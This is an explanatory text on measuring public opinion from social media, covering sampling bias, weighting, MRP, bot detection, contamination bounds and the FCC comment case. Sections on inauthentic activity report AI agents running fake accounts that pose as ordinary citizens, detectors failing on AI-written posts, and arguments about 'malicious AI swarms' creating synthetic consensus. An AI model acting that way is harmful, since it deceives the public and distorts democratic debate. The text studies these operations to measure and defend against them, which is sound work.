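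| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Range if the CDC count were 5% out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 |

The smallest survey came closest to the official figure, which fell within its 95% ranges in 10 of 11 rounds. The Census survey's ranges missed it almost every time, and Delphi–Facebook's were too narrow to see on a chart. In April 2021, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly answers were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its ρ was only about 0.01, far smaller than in the city example, but the United States has about 255 million adults, so the middle term of the formula was more than 30.

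Bradley and colleagues found that the trends were wrong as well as the levels. The errors were only a few points in January but grew through the spring, so both large surveys exaggerated the speed of the vaccine rollout. Many analysts would accept a wrong level and hope that the trend is right, and Delphi–Facebook's designers had recommended their survey for comparisons over time and between places, while advising caution about single figures. In March the two surveys' rankings of the states by vaccination rate barely matched the CDC's, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, though by May these had risen to 0.78 and 0.74.

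A measured trend can be wrong even when nobody's willingness to post changes. Suppose support for the congestion charge rises from 10% to 30% and supporters are always twice as likely to post. The analyst will report a rise from 18% to 46%, which is 28 points instead of 20. A change in who posts can also create a false trend. If opponents lose interest one week and their posting rate falls from 5% to 4%, measured support rises from 57.1% to 62.5% without anyone changing their mind. This is a serious problem for social media, where Li found that events drive participation.

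The vaccine study does not show that small surveys are reliable. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the benchmark. The Axios–Ipsos question was also worded differently. It asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and "Yes, I have" was one of the answers. The study's three main surveys asked people directly, while an estimate from social media has the same selection problem plus errors in labelling posts.

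The most famous example is from 1936, when the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed millions of mock ballots, largely to people on lists of telephone subscribers and car owners. More than two million came back, and they gave Alf Landon, the Republican candidate for president, about 57% of the two-party vote. He got less than 38%, and Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. By the formula above, the magazine's estimate was as accurate as one from a random sample of about six voters.

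### When weighting works

Pollsters could reply that they always weight their samples, and weighting can correct even very unrepresentative ones. During the 2012 presidential campaign, Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled Xbox players, who were overwhelmingly young and male. They adjusted the answers with MRP, and Cerina and Duch describe the resulting state estimates as a success and a foundation for later work.

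The Xbox poll worked because the researchers could measure the traits that made gamers different from other voters. They adjusted for party identification and 2008 vote as well as age and sex, which together explain much of how an American will vote. Young Democratic men who play Xbox vote much like other young Democratic men, so the adjustment left little bias.

Age could serve the same purpose in the city if it were the only thing that affected who posts. That was the case in the worked example of MRP, where the accounts skewed young and the adjustment brought a raw 52% down to the true 40%.

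Now go back to the original problem, in which 10% of supporters and 5% of opponents post in every age group.

| Age group | Adults | True support | Supporters who post | Opponents who post | Posters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 300,000 | 60% | 18,000 | 6,000 | 75.0% |
| 35 to 59 | 400,000 | 40% | 16,000 | 12,000 | 57.1% |
| 60 and over | 300,000 | 20% | 6,000 | 12,000 | 33.3% |

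Weighting these groups by their number of adults gives 55.4%, which is barely better than the raw 57.1%. The weighting raises the effective sample size from about eight people to about ten. Age weights correct the mix of ages, but they cannot correct the error within each age group.

Weighting by more characteristics helps only if they explain why supporters post more. If most of the keenest posters were cyclists, weighting by how people travel to work would remove much of the error, provided the analyst could tell who cycles and knew how many cyclists the city has. Ordinary characteristics can fall well short, as they did in the vaccine surveys. Delphi–Facebook did not weight by education or race, and its sample's share of people without a degree was nearly 20 points too low, which explains part of its error. But the Census survey weighted by both, and its estimate of vaccine uptake was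 still more than ten points too high in late May.

Bradley and colleagues also took one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll from March and weighted it by only age and sex, as Delphi–Facebook did. The reweighted poll overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook overestimated it by 11 points in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from how the two surveys found people and who agreed to answer.

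### Correcting for opinion itself

Cerina and Duch accept that social media users select themselves partly by their opinions. The site Gab attracts right-wing users, for example, so even a perfectly random sample of its users would be selected partly by vote. Weighting by age, sex and state can't fix this, so in their study of the 2020 election they added a correction modeled on 2001 work on rare events by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng.

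Researchers who study rare events such as wars often collect every war and only a small sample of peaceful cases. War then looks far more common in their data than it is in reality. King and Zeng showed how to undo this in a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes. Such a model works with the logarithm of the odds. If supporters are twice as likely as opponents to enter the data, the odds of support double in every group, and doubling the odds always adds the same amount to their logarithm:

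shift = ln(supporters' posting rate ÷ opponents' posting rate) = ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

In the table of age groups, the true odds among the youngest adults are 3 to 2, but among posters of that age they are 3 to 1. Among the oldest, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2. Because the odds double in every group, the shift affects only the model's intercept, the baseline to which it adds the effects of age, sex and so on. Subtracting 0.69 from the intercept returns the estimates to 60%, 40% and 20% for the age groups and 40% for the city.

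But the analyst needs the 10% and the 5% to calculate the shift. Each is the number of posters on one side divided by the number of people on that side in the whole city, and that second number is what the council wanted to know in the first place. People who study wars don't have this problem, because they can look up how many there have been.

Cerina and Duch took the missing number from other polls. For each party, they averaged the national figures that FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined polls, published during the 2020 campaign. They argue that national polling has stayed accurate over time and across countries, and that estimating opinion in small areas is harder. On that view, conventional polls supply the overall level and the posts supply the differences between states. This division is sensible, but it means the national figure is not independent evidence about national opinion.

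In the city example, the final estimate depends heavily on the outside figure. If the analyst guesses that 45% of residents support the charge, the correction becomes ln 1.63 instead of ln 2, and the final estimate is 44.5%, almost the same as the guess. Elections attract enough polls to provide a good guess, but a local congestion charge probably has none, and a council with a reliable poll would have little need for the posts.

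Cerina and Duch tested the correction on 150 simulated populations of a million people. When people's opinions affected whether they entered the sample, the average bias of MRP was about 9 points greater than under random sampling without the correction, and 1.5 points greater with it. The method worked well until around 70% of a party's supporters were missing from the platform. Even with the correction, the models' 90% ranges contained the true value less often than under random sampling, by 15 percentage points. Larger samples tended to make this coverage worse, which is consistent with the Big Data Paradox. Their firm advice to use the correction applies when the true population share is available, which it is not during a live campaign.

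On real data from 2020, the correction removed only part of the bias. The estimates from X still had too many Democrats and too few Republicans, and with the best set of labels the average error in the margin between the parties was 5 points. FiveThirtyEight's own state forecasts were off by 4 points in the same direction, but the same model had no average bias when fitted to the American National Election Studies. This suggests that the leftover error came from the X sample or the labels rather than from the outside figure. One possible reason is that a single shift assumes the same posting ratio in every group. If young supporters were twice as likely to post as young opponents, and older supporters four times as likely as older opponents, subtracting ln 2 from both groups would still leave the estimate for the older group too favourable.

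The analyst could also estimate the correction from a question whose answer is public. Since June 2021 the AP–NORC poll has weighted its COVID surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count, and Bradley and colleagues think that a known error on one question might help to correct others. Suppose that two-thirds of the city's posters had voted for a mayor who won half the vote. The mayor's voters must then be twice as likely to post as everyone else, and the analyst could apply the same ratio to the charge. This assumes that whatever makes the mayor's voters post more has the same effect on the charge's supporters. That is plausible if the charge was the mayor's main promise, but much less so if the mayor never mentioned it.

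If no such question exists, the analyst can at least publish a range based on posting rates instead of the usual margin of error. If supporters might be anywhere from half to twice as likely to post as opponents, and 57.1% of posters are in favour, true support could be between 40% and 72.7%.

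## How much activity is inauthentic, and can it be filtered out?

So far we have assumed that every account in the city belongs to a real adult who lives there. But some of the accounts posting about the congestion charge may belong to a lobby group, a foreign government or a company that sells comments. The analyst wants to know the contamination share, e, and to remove these accounts before estimating public opinion.

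### "Bot" and "inauthentic" mean different things

*Αμερικανικές εκλογές* (Νιάκα, 2026), a Greek news report on the US elections, describes dozens of videos in which people who appeared to be ordinary citizens spontaneously backed a Democratic candidate in Michigan. The videos drew millions of views and came from paid accounts, mostly in India. The headline calls the accounts "bots", which are accounts operated by software, but these accounts were inauthentic because they posed as ordinary supporters, whether or not software ran them.

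A filter that detects only automated accounts would miss inauthentic accounts run by people, so the analyst needs to know which kinds are likely to be in the data.

The simplest inauthentic accounts like, repost or comment automatically. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Kommentare täuschten Zustimmung vor*, reports on a commercial network of more than a thousand Instagram accounts that used automated comments to fake approval and activity. The accounts are no longer on the platform. Other inauthentic accounts belong to people who post as instructed, which is called astroturfing because it imitates a grassroots movement.

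Newer inauthentic accounts are run by AI agents, which use a language model to write original replies to other people's posts. In September 2026 *The New York Times* published an investigation into agents that ran thousands of fake accounts for state-backed groups in China and Iran and for two private Israeli firms. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false information about politics and current events.

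Any of these accounts may work in groups, but many genuine accounts do too. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, treat coordination, inauthenticity and harmfulness as separate properties. For example, activists who agree to post at the same hour are coordinated but authentic, and someone with a single fake profile is inauthentic but uncoordinated. They also cite studies that found a weak correlation or none between coordination and automation, and give online fan communities as an example of people who coordinate by hand.

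The Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) notes that covert campaigns go well beyond elections and disinformation. Some try to change what people think other people believe. An opinion estimate is a statement about what other people believe, so a campaign like this could distort the council's figure without persuading any residents.

### From under 5% to over 40%

Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of manipulation online, examined the 2026 race for governor of Georgia. It found that in some periods, including debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). That is the peak, so the average over the whole campaign must have been lower. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another.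 They attacked both candidates, and Cyabra did not establish who ran them, from where or why.

The *New York Times* investigation includes a rare count from an operator. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to AI agents, but only about 1,000 worked, according to its co-founder Maor Sellek. The accounts posted content both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Sellek described the project as defensive research and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. This count is more direct than Cyabra's because it does not depend on a detector, but it can't be turned into a contamination share without a total number of accounts to compare it with.

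Figures for Twitter, now X, also vary widely. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a study of how the mix of contributors affects measures of sentiment, brings together the company's own disclosures and a dataset of labelled accounts. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites an older academic estimate.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Result |
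|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own disclosures | False or spam accounts among "monetizable" daily users | Under 5% |
| Academic estimate for 2017 | Bots among Twitter users | 9% to 15% |
| Labelled Twitter dataset | Bots among accounts | 43% |
| The same dataset | Posts by bots among all posts | 52% |
| Cyabra, Georgia, 2026 | Replies on X from accounts classified as inauthentic | Up to 25% |

These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. Monetizable users are those the company can show advertisements to, which leaves out accounts that post only through software. The labelled dataset may not contain bots in the same proportion as the platform does. Two of the figures count posts and the others count accounts, and these shares can differ greatly if inauthentic accounts post more often than genuine ones. If each inauthentic account in Georgia replied ten times as often as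 a genuine one, inauthentic accounts could produce 25% of the replies while making up about 3% of the accounts. The contamination share would then be 25% for an analyst who counts replies and about 3% for one who counts each account once, as PoSSUM does.

Some inauthentic accounts never enter an opinion estimate because they only follow other accounts and have no posts for a model to read. According to Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026), researchers reported thousands of suspicious accounts following Swedish political voices before the 2026 election. These inflate follower counts, but any that never post would not affect an estimate based on posts.

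### Why nobody has a true count

A successful inauthentic account looks genuine, so nobody outside the operation knows to count it. In *TeleTwin*, a study of the messaging platform Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) explain that real platforms offer almost no ground truth, meaning cases where the right answer is known. Researchers often rely instead on lists of accounts that a platform has suspended or removed, but these lists are incomplete and favour the kinds of account the platform can already detect. Telegram does not publish such a list.

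The datasets researchers use to train and test detectors have a similar weakness. TwiBot-22, one of the largest, labels a million Twitter users as bots or humans. Its labels come from software that merged the results of eight hand-written rules and seven existing classifiers, not from asking the users who they were. A high score on TwiBot-22 therefore shows that a new detector agrees with older ones, which may or may not be right.

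Platforms can best count inauthentic accounts, since they hold login records that outsiders never see. But these accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*), which gives companies a reason not to search for them thoroughly.

Posting activity after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October 2026 did not reveal how many social media accounts are Russian-run. Viral posts claimed that such accounts had fallen silent in communities around Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's supporters and Reform UK. If they had, the size of the drop would have suggested how many there were. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by Graphika, a company that maps online communities, found that accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365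 posts on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. This fall was well within the normal range, since the Sunday count had moved by as much as 38% in the previous weeks. The chart behind many of the claims showed traffic from Yandex's network, which is mostly the company's search engine reading web pages. The steady number of posts does not show that Russian-run accounts are rare, because their operators may never have used Yandex's servers.

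### How detectors work

#### Judging an account

Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, scores how likely a Twitter account is to be run by software. Between September 2020 and June 2023 it received about 251 million queries about 99 million accounts, according to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026). The latest version, Botometer X, uses more than 1,000 features, which *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) groups into six categories: the profile, the account's friends, its network, the timing of its posts, its language and its sentiment. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at how an account's behaviour changes. PoSSUM uses a much simpler check of the same general kind, asking GPT-4o a single question about whether an account belongs to a real person.

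Botometer's score runs from 0 to 1, and the analyst has to choose the cut-off for calling an account a bot. The French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* notes that researchers have used cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.76, so an account that scores 0.5 would count as a bot in some papers but not in others. The study found 11 suspected bots when it checked its own Twitter sample with Botometer, but kept them all because the tool is known to flag real people. Botometer also does little to detect people who post on instruction, because its score measures automation.

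#### Judging the text

Detectors can also estimate whether a language model wrote a post. *Deepfake tweets automatic detection* (2024) reported that its best model, RoBERTa, reached about 90% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on human-written and machine-written posts. But the machine-written tweets in that test came from older systems such as GPT-2.

*When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on posts written by GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. A detector trained for the task classified between 86% and 95% of posts correctly, depending on the prompt used to generate the machine-written ones. When it was limited to flagging only 1% of human posts, it caught between 29% and 84% of the machine-written ones. At the same limit, another detector caught about 1%, the same as random guessing.

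AI-written posts are no easier to detect in a real network. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) applied text detectors to fox8, a group of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT. Posts that revealed they were AI-written mostly scored very high, but the other posts' scores were spread across the whole range, so no cut-off would have separated them from human posts.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not reliably show whether a post expresses a real person's opinion. A pensioner may use a chatbot to tidy up her own complaint about the congestion charge, while a lobby group's employee may write a fake resident's posts without using AI.

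#### Comparing accounts with each other

Coordination detectors flag accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. Cinelli and colleagues collected 11.3 million tweets by 1.18 million users in the month before Britain's 2019 general election. They represented each user by the tweets that user had retweeted, giving less weight to popular tweets because thousands of unconnected people share those. They then compared every pair of users and classified those in the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated.

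This method ranks users by how suspicious they look, but it can't measure how common coordination is. Because it always keeps the top 1% of pairs, it would label some users as coordinated even in a month with no campaign. Cinelli and colleagues also report that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

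The clearest successes involve astroturfing. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found very similar patterns in campaigns on several continents. It attributes this to motive. People who post under instruction do not care about the cause as real activists do, so many put little effort into inventing distinct characters or varying their accounts' behavior. This explanation fits human employees, but it is less clear that it applies to AI agents, which do not get bored.

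#### Combining the methods

A text detector that is too unreliable to judge a single post may still reveal a campaign. Suppose it catches 80% of artificial posts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If residents write 200 genuine posts about the congestion charge in an ordinary hour, it will flag about 10 of them, give or take 3. If a campaign adds 50 artificial posts, the number of flags rises to about 50, far more than chance would explain. If the campaign adds only 5, the number rises to about 14, which could easily be chance.

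*Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) found the same thing in practice. Its unreliable classifiers could detect campaigns as long as a large amount of artificial content appeared at the same time. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) describes a fuller version of the approach. Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages and placed them in real streams of posts, so that the right answers were known. RoBERTa performed best of the detectors tested, and when Grimme grouped its results by time, user and topic, the planted campaigns showed up clearly.

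In real posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Nobody knows which of those posts were really artificial, so the increase is in messages the detector classified that way, and some may have come from genuine voters using a chatbot. A method like this is more useful to the council's analyst for deciding which days or topics to distrust than for deciding which accounts to delete.

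### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI agents working together will make inauthentic activity considerably harder to detect. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

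In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI could change. They argue that thousands of AI agents could join different communities, speak as their members do and agree with one another, creating a "synthetic consensus" among voices that seem independent.

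Coordinated accounts that pass as independent people would undermine opinion estimates in particular. A sample of 1,000 accounts is informative because it represents 1,000 people who made up their own minds. Coordination detectors also assume that real people act independently, so they look for accounts that are too similar. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that real people may be mistaken for bots, and that genuine grassroots movements, which often arise in sudden bursts, are hard to tell from a swarm of coordinated accounts. They recommend constant monitoring with public audits. They do not expect to prevent manipulation completely, so they aim to make it harder to carry out and easier to discover.

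Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present the harms as conditional. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (October 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. The cases in *The New York Times* are at least a step towards swarms, because US officials said agents had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. But nine out of ten of IntelEye's accounts did not work, and Sellek said the agents' comments did not increase engagement much. He has an interest in playing down their effect, though a company that sells influence usually has an interest in exaggerating it.

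According to the paper on Africa, about 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025. Journalists, election monitors and policymakers could therefore mistake a synthetic consensus among internet users for the opinion of a whole country.

### What a filter does to 10,000 accounts

Suppose an analyst has collected 10,000 accounts, and a detector catches 80% of inauthentic accounts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If the contamination share is 20%, the collection contains 2,000 inauthentic accounts and 8,000 genuine ones. The detector catches 1,600 of the inauthentic accounts and misses 400. It also flags 400 genuine accounts, which leaves 7,600. After the analyst deletes the flagged accounts, 400 of the remaining 8,000 are inauthentic, so the contamination share has fallen from 20% to 5%.

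If 5% of accounts are inauthentic, the same detector catches 400 of them but also flags 475 genuine accounts, so 54% of the accounts it flags belong to real people. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are so many more genuine accounts that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of inauthentic accounts it catches.

| Contamination share before | Inauthentic accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Genuine share of those flagged | Contamination share after |
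|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 43% | 3,440 | 285 | 8% | 13.7% |

The last column follows a simple rule. Filtering multiplies the odds that an account is inauthentic by the same amount each time:

odds after = odds before × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

The multiplier here is 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. An inauthentic share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.21 lowers the odds to about 0.053, a share of 5%.

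The share of accounts that a detector flags is not the contamination share, although headlines often treat it that way. In a collection with no inauthentic accounts at all, this detector would still flag 5%. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

contamination share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If Cyabra's system had these error rates and flagged one in four replies, the true share of inauthentic replies would be about 27%. If it still caught 80% of inauthentic replies but wrongly flagged 16.6% of genuine ones, the true share would be about 13%. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured a false-alarm rate of 16.6% on Telegram, so that rate is plausible.

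### When the filter removes one side

Deleting 475 real people at random does little harm, since 9,025 genuine accounts give nearly the same estimate as 9,500. But the estimate becomes biased if the detector flags genuine accounts on one side more often than on the other. Suppose members of a taxi drivers' association all paste the same objection to the congestion charge. They are real residents and they mean it, but a coordination detector may well flag them. The analyst would then delete opponents of the charge and keep its supporters, which introduces a new selection bias.

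Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much more often detectors wrongly flag some kinds of channels than others. They collected about a million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, and a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They added channels running invented campaigns, set each detector to catch 80% of them, and counted how many real channels it flagged by mistake. For the hardest campaign to detect, a detector that compares the meaning of posts wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran and 16% of pro-Russian ones. It flagged 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones.

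A detector that compares wording leaned the other way, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones in the weeks around the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The sample had only eight Israeli channels, so these rates are rough, and they describe channels, not individual users. The rates probably differ because some channels relay the same news agencies or echo one another, which makes them look like a campaign. Analysts can't assume that detection errors always favour the same side, even within one set of channels.

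A sample of 1,000 genuine accounts that matches the city's population would have 400 supporters and 600 opponents. If a detector wrongly removes 2% of the supporters and 30% of the opponents, 392 supporters and 420 opponents remain, and measured support rises from 40% to 48.3%. The same error would occur if supporters were 1.4 times as likely to post as opponents. Swapping the two removal rates would lower measured support to 32.3%.

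A low false-alarm rate limits the error from removing genuine accounts. If the detector removes 50 of the 1,000 genuine accounts, or 5%, the error is largest when all 50 are on the same side. Estimated support would then be 42.1% if they were all opponents and 36.8% if they were all supporters, compared with 40% among all 1,000, an error of about three points at most.

The analyst can also test for this bias by running the detector on the accounts of survey respondents who agreed to share their account names. These respondents are known to be real people, and their answers show which side they are on. Joseph and colleagues used this kind of data to compare people's tweets with their survey answers. Suppose the detector flags 3% of the supporters among these respondents and 12% of the opponents. The analyst can then divide the number of supporters left after filtering by 0.97 and the number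 of opponents by 0.88. This restores the balance between genuine accounts, provided that people who share their account names are flagged about as often as other genuine users. It doesn't correct for inauthentic accounts that the detector missed.

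## How far can inauthentic accounts move an estimate?

Filters rarely catch every inauthentic account, so some usually stay in the data. Their effect on the estimate depends on how many there are and which side they take.

In the city, 70,000 real residents post about the congestion charge, and 40,000 of them (57.1%) support it. Suppose a lobby group adds 17,500 invented residents who all support it too. The analyst now has 87,500 accounts, of which 20% are inauthentic, and 57,500 supporters, so the estimate rises to 65.7%. In general, the observed share is a weighted average:

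observed share = (1 − e) × genuine share + e × share among inauthentic accounts

For the city, the estimate is 0.8 × 57.1% + 0.2 × 100% = 65.7%. The detector from the earlier example would leave 3,500 invented residents among 70,000 accounts, which would lower e to 5% and the estimate to 59.3%.

Subtracting the genuine share from both sides gives the error:

error = e × (share among inauthentic accounts − genuine share)

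The error can never be larger than e, so if 5% of accounts are inauthentic, they cannot move an estimate by more than five points. The error also depends on how much the inauthentic accounts disagree with the genuine ones. If the 17,500 invented residents all opposed the charge, the estimate would fall by 11.4 points to 45.7%. That is a bigger change than the 8.6 points their support added, because most real posters are supporters. If 57.1% of the invented residents supported the charge, they would have no effect. IntelEye's AI agents posted both for and against Netanyahu, so even a large number of them might have changed an estimate very little.

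Deleting every invented resident would bring the estimate back to 57.1%, still far above the true 40%. A lobby group that invented opponents of the charge would have made the estimate more accurate.

### When nobody knows which side the accounts are on

An analyst may have a fair idea of how many accounts are inauthentic without knowing what they were set up to promote. Suppose the analyst sees 65.7% support and knows that e is 20%. At one extreme, all the inauthentic accounts support the charge. Genuine supporters are then 45.7% of all accounts, and genuine accounts are 80%, so genuine support is 45.7 ÷ 80 = 57.1%. At the other extreme, all the inauthentic accounts oppose it. Every supporter is then genuine, and genuine support is 65.7 ÷ 80 = 82.1%. Writing q for the observed share, the general result is:

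(q − e) ÷ (1 − e) ≤ genuine share ≤ q ÷ (1 − e)

If the lower end is below zero or the upper end is above 100%, the analyst sets it to zero or 100%. Otherwise the range is e ÷ (1 − e) wide, which is 25 points here.

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived these bounds in a 1992 working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, which became *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). Statisticians had mostly dealt with bad data by looking for a single estimate that a few errors would not change much. Horowitz and Manski argued that when the data cannot single out one answer, it is more natural to report the range of answers consistent with the data.

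Their method needs only an upper limit on e. The analyst puts the limit into the formula in place of e, and the result covers every smaller value, because the range for a small e lies inside the range for a larger one. A looser limit gives a less precise estimate. If the true contamination share is 5% but the analyst can rule out only values above 20%, the range is 57.1% to 82.1%, compared with 63.9% to 69.2% if the true share were known. With a limit of 43%, the share of bots in the labelled Twitter dataset, genuine support could be anywhere from 39.8% to 100%.

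Once e exceeds both the observed share in favour and the observed share against, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the data contain no information about genuine opinion. In the city, e reaches that point at 65.7%.

The formula discards inauthentic accounts as extra entries. But sometimes an inauthentic account replaces a real person's entry, as when a hijacker takes over a resident's account and posts from it. If hijackers choose their victims without regard to opinion, the remaining accounts can represent the victims and the formula still works. If hijackers might have targeted one side, Horowitz and Manski show that the range is wider, running from q − e to q + e, or 45.7% to 85.7% in the city.

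An analyst who assumes that every inauthentic account supports the charge gets a single figure, 57.1%, instead of a range. The assumption is reasonable if the accounts trace back to a lobby group that wants the charge, but otherwise it is a guess. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). The stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

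Ranges like these can still be narrow enough to use. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, applied the same reasoning to cases where the population table that MRP needs is incomplete. Census offices often publish population counts by age and sex, and by sex and education, but not by all three at once. Marbach calculated the lowest and highest MRP estimates that the published tables allow. For a set of Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to tell regions with higher support from those with lower support.

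The council's analyst has a harder problem, because the range for genuine posters doesn't cover residents who don't post. If supporters might be anywhere from half to twice as likely to post as opponents, the range of 57.1% to 82.1% among genuine posters becomes 40% to 90% for the city. True support is 40%, at the bottom of that range.

### Turning a minority into half

Someone who pays for invented supporters may care less about adding a few points than about making a minority view look like the majority's. Let p be genuine support, below 50%, and suppose every inauthentic account is in favour. Setting the observed share to one half gives 0.5 = (1 − e) × p + e, and solving for e gives the tipping share:

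tipping share = (0.5 − p) ÷ (1 − p)

Counting accounts gives the same answer. With 1,000 genuine accounts, of which 480 are in favour and 520 against, the lobby group needs 40 invented supporters to produce a tie. Those 40 would make up 3.8% of the 1,040 accounts.

| Genuine support | In favour and against, out of 1,000 genuine accounts | Invented supporters needed for a tie | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|
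| 49% | 490 and 510 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 48% | 480 and 520 | 40 | 3.8% |
| 45% | 450 and 550 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 40% | 400 and 600 | 200 | 16.7% |
| 30% | 300 and 700 | 400 | 28.6% |
| 20% | 200 and 800 | 600 | 37.5% |

Estimates on close questions are therefore easily reversed. The 5% contamination that remained after filtering would be enough to reverse a 48–52 split, but not a 45–55 one. Conventional online polls have the same weakness in principle. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows* reports political scientist Sean Westwood's calculation that adding 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in polls from the final week of the 2024 campaign. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that nobody has demonstrated contamination with a real impact of that kind.

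On lopsided questions, a modest number of fake accounts can badly distort the size of the minority without changing which side is ahead. If 2% of genuine accounts want to abolish the city's buses and 5% of all accounts are fakes that support abolition, measured support is 6.9%, more than three times the real figure. A newspaper could then report a fast-growing movement when most of the measured supporters are fake accounts run by one lobby group.

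### Why a few accounts can count for a lot

The formula so far gives every account the same weight, so in a poll of 1,000 accounts, each supplies 0.1% of the result. But suppose people over 75 make up 5% of the city's adults, and only five accounts in the sample appear to belong to them. Weighting by population gives those five accounts 5% of the result, or 1% each, ten times as much as before.

If all five are invented supporters of the charge and real support in that age group is 40%, the group adds 5 points to the city's estimate when it should add 2. Five accounts out of 1,000 have then moved the result by 3 points, compared with 0.3 points without weighting. The mixture formula still works as long as e is the inauthentic accounts' share of the total weight (5%), not of the number of accounts (0.5%).

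Pooling in MRP reduces this effect. If the average is 40% and again counts as much as six extra accounts, estimated support among the over-75s is (5 + 2.4) / (5 + 6), or 67%, instead of 100%. The error in the city's estimate falls from 3 points to about 1.4.

Pooling works here because the fakes are concentrated in one small group. If the lobby group spreads its invented residents evenly across all ages, the average is wrong, and pulling the groups towards it does not correct the error. Pooling also has a drawback when the accounts are real, because the model cannot distinguish five fakes from five pensioners with unusual views and gives both less weight. In a real MRP model, the data determine the strength of the pull, so fakes that make the age groups look more different from one another will weaken it.

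Quotas like PoSSUM's add a related weakness. An account that claims to belong to a rare type of person fills an empty place and then carries a large weight, while the system often discards accounts that claim to belong to a common type. This matters even if lobby groups don't know about it, because fakes that happen to claim rare characteristics will get through more often than other fakes.

### 22 million comments on net neutrality

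In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, asked for public comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging extra for faster access to them. The comments are digital traces, though not social media posts. Investigators later worked out how many were fake on each side, which is known in few other cases.

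The consulting firm Emprata analysed 21.77 million of the comments. Its *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket* reports that, taken at face value, 60.1% opposed repeal and 39.5% favoured it. But 7.75 million comments came from disposable email addresses and had nearly identical wording, and virtually all of them opposed repeal. Without them, 61% favoured repeal.

Broadband for America, an industry group that wanted the repeal, had commissioned the analysis. Next TV's *Survey* reports that the group also left out 1.72 million comments from foreign addresses, almost all of them against repeal, to arrive at 69.9% in favour. Emprata itself warned that any conclusion would depend on which comments the reader considered real.

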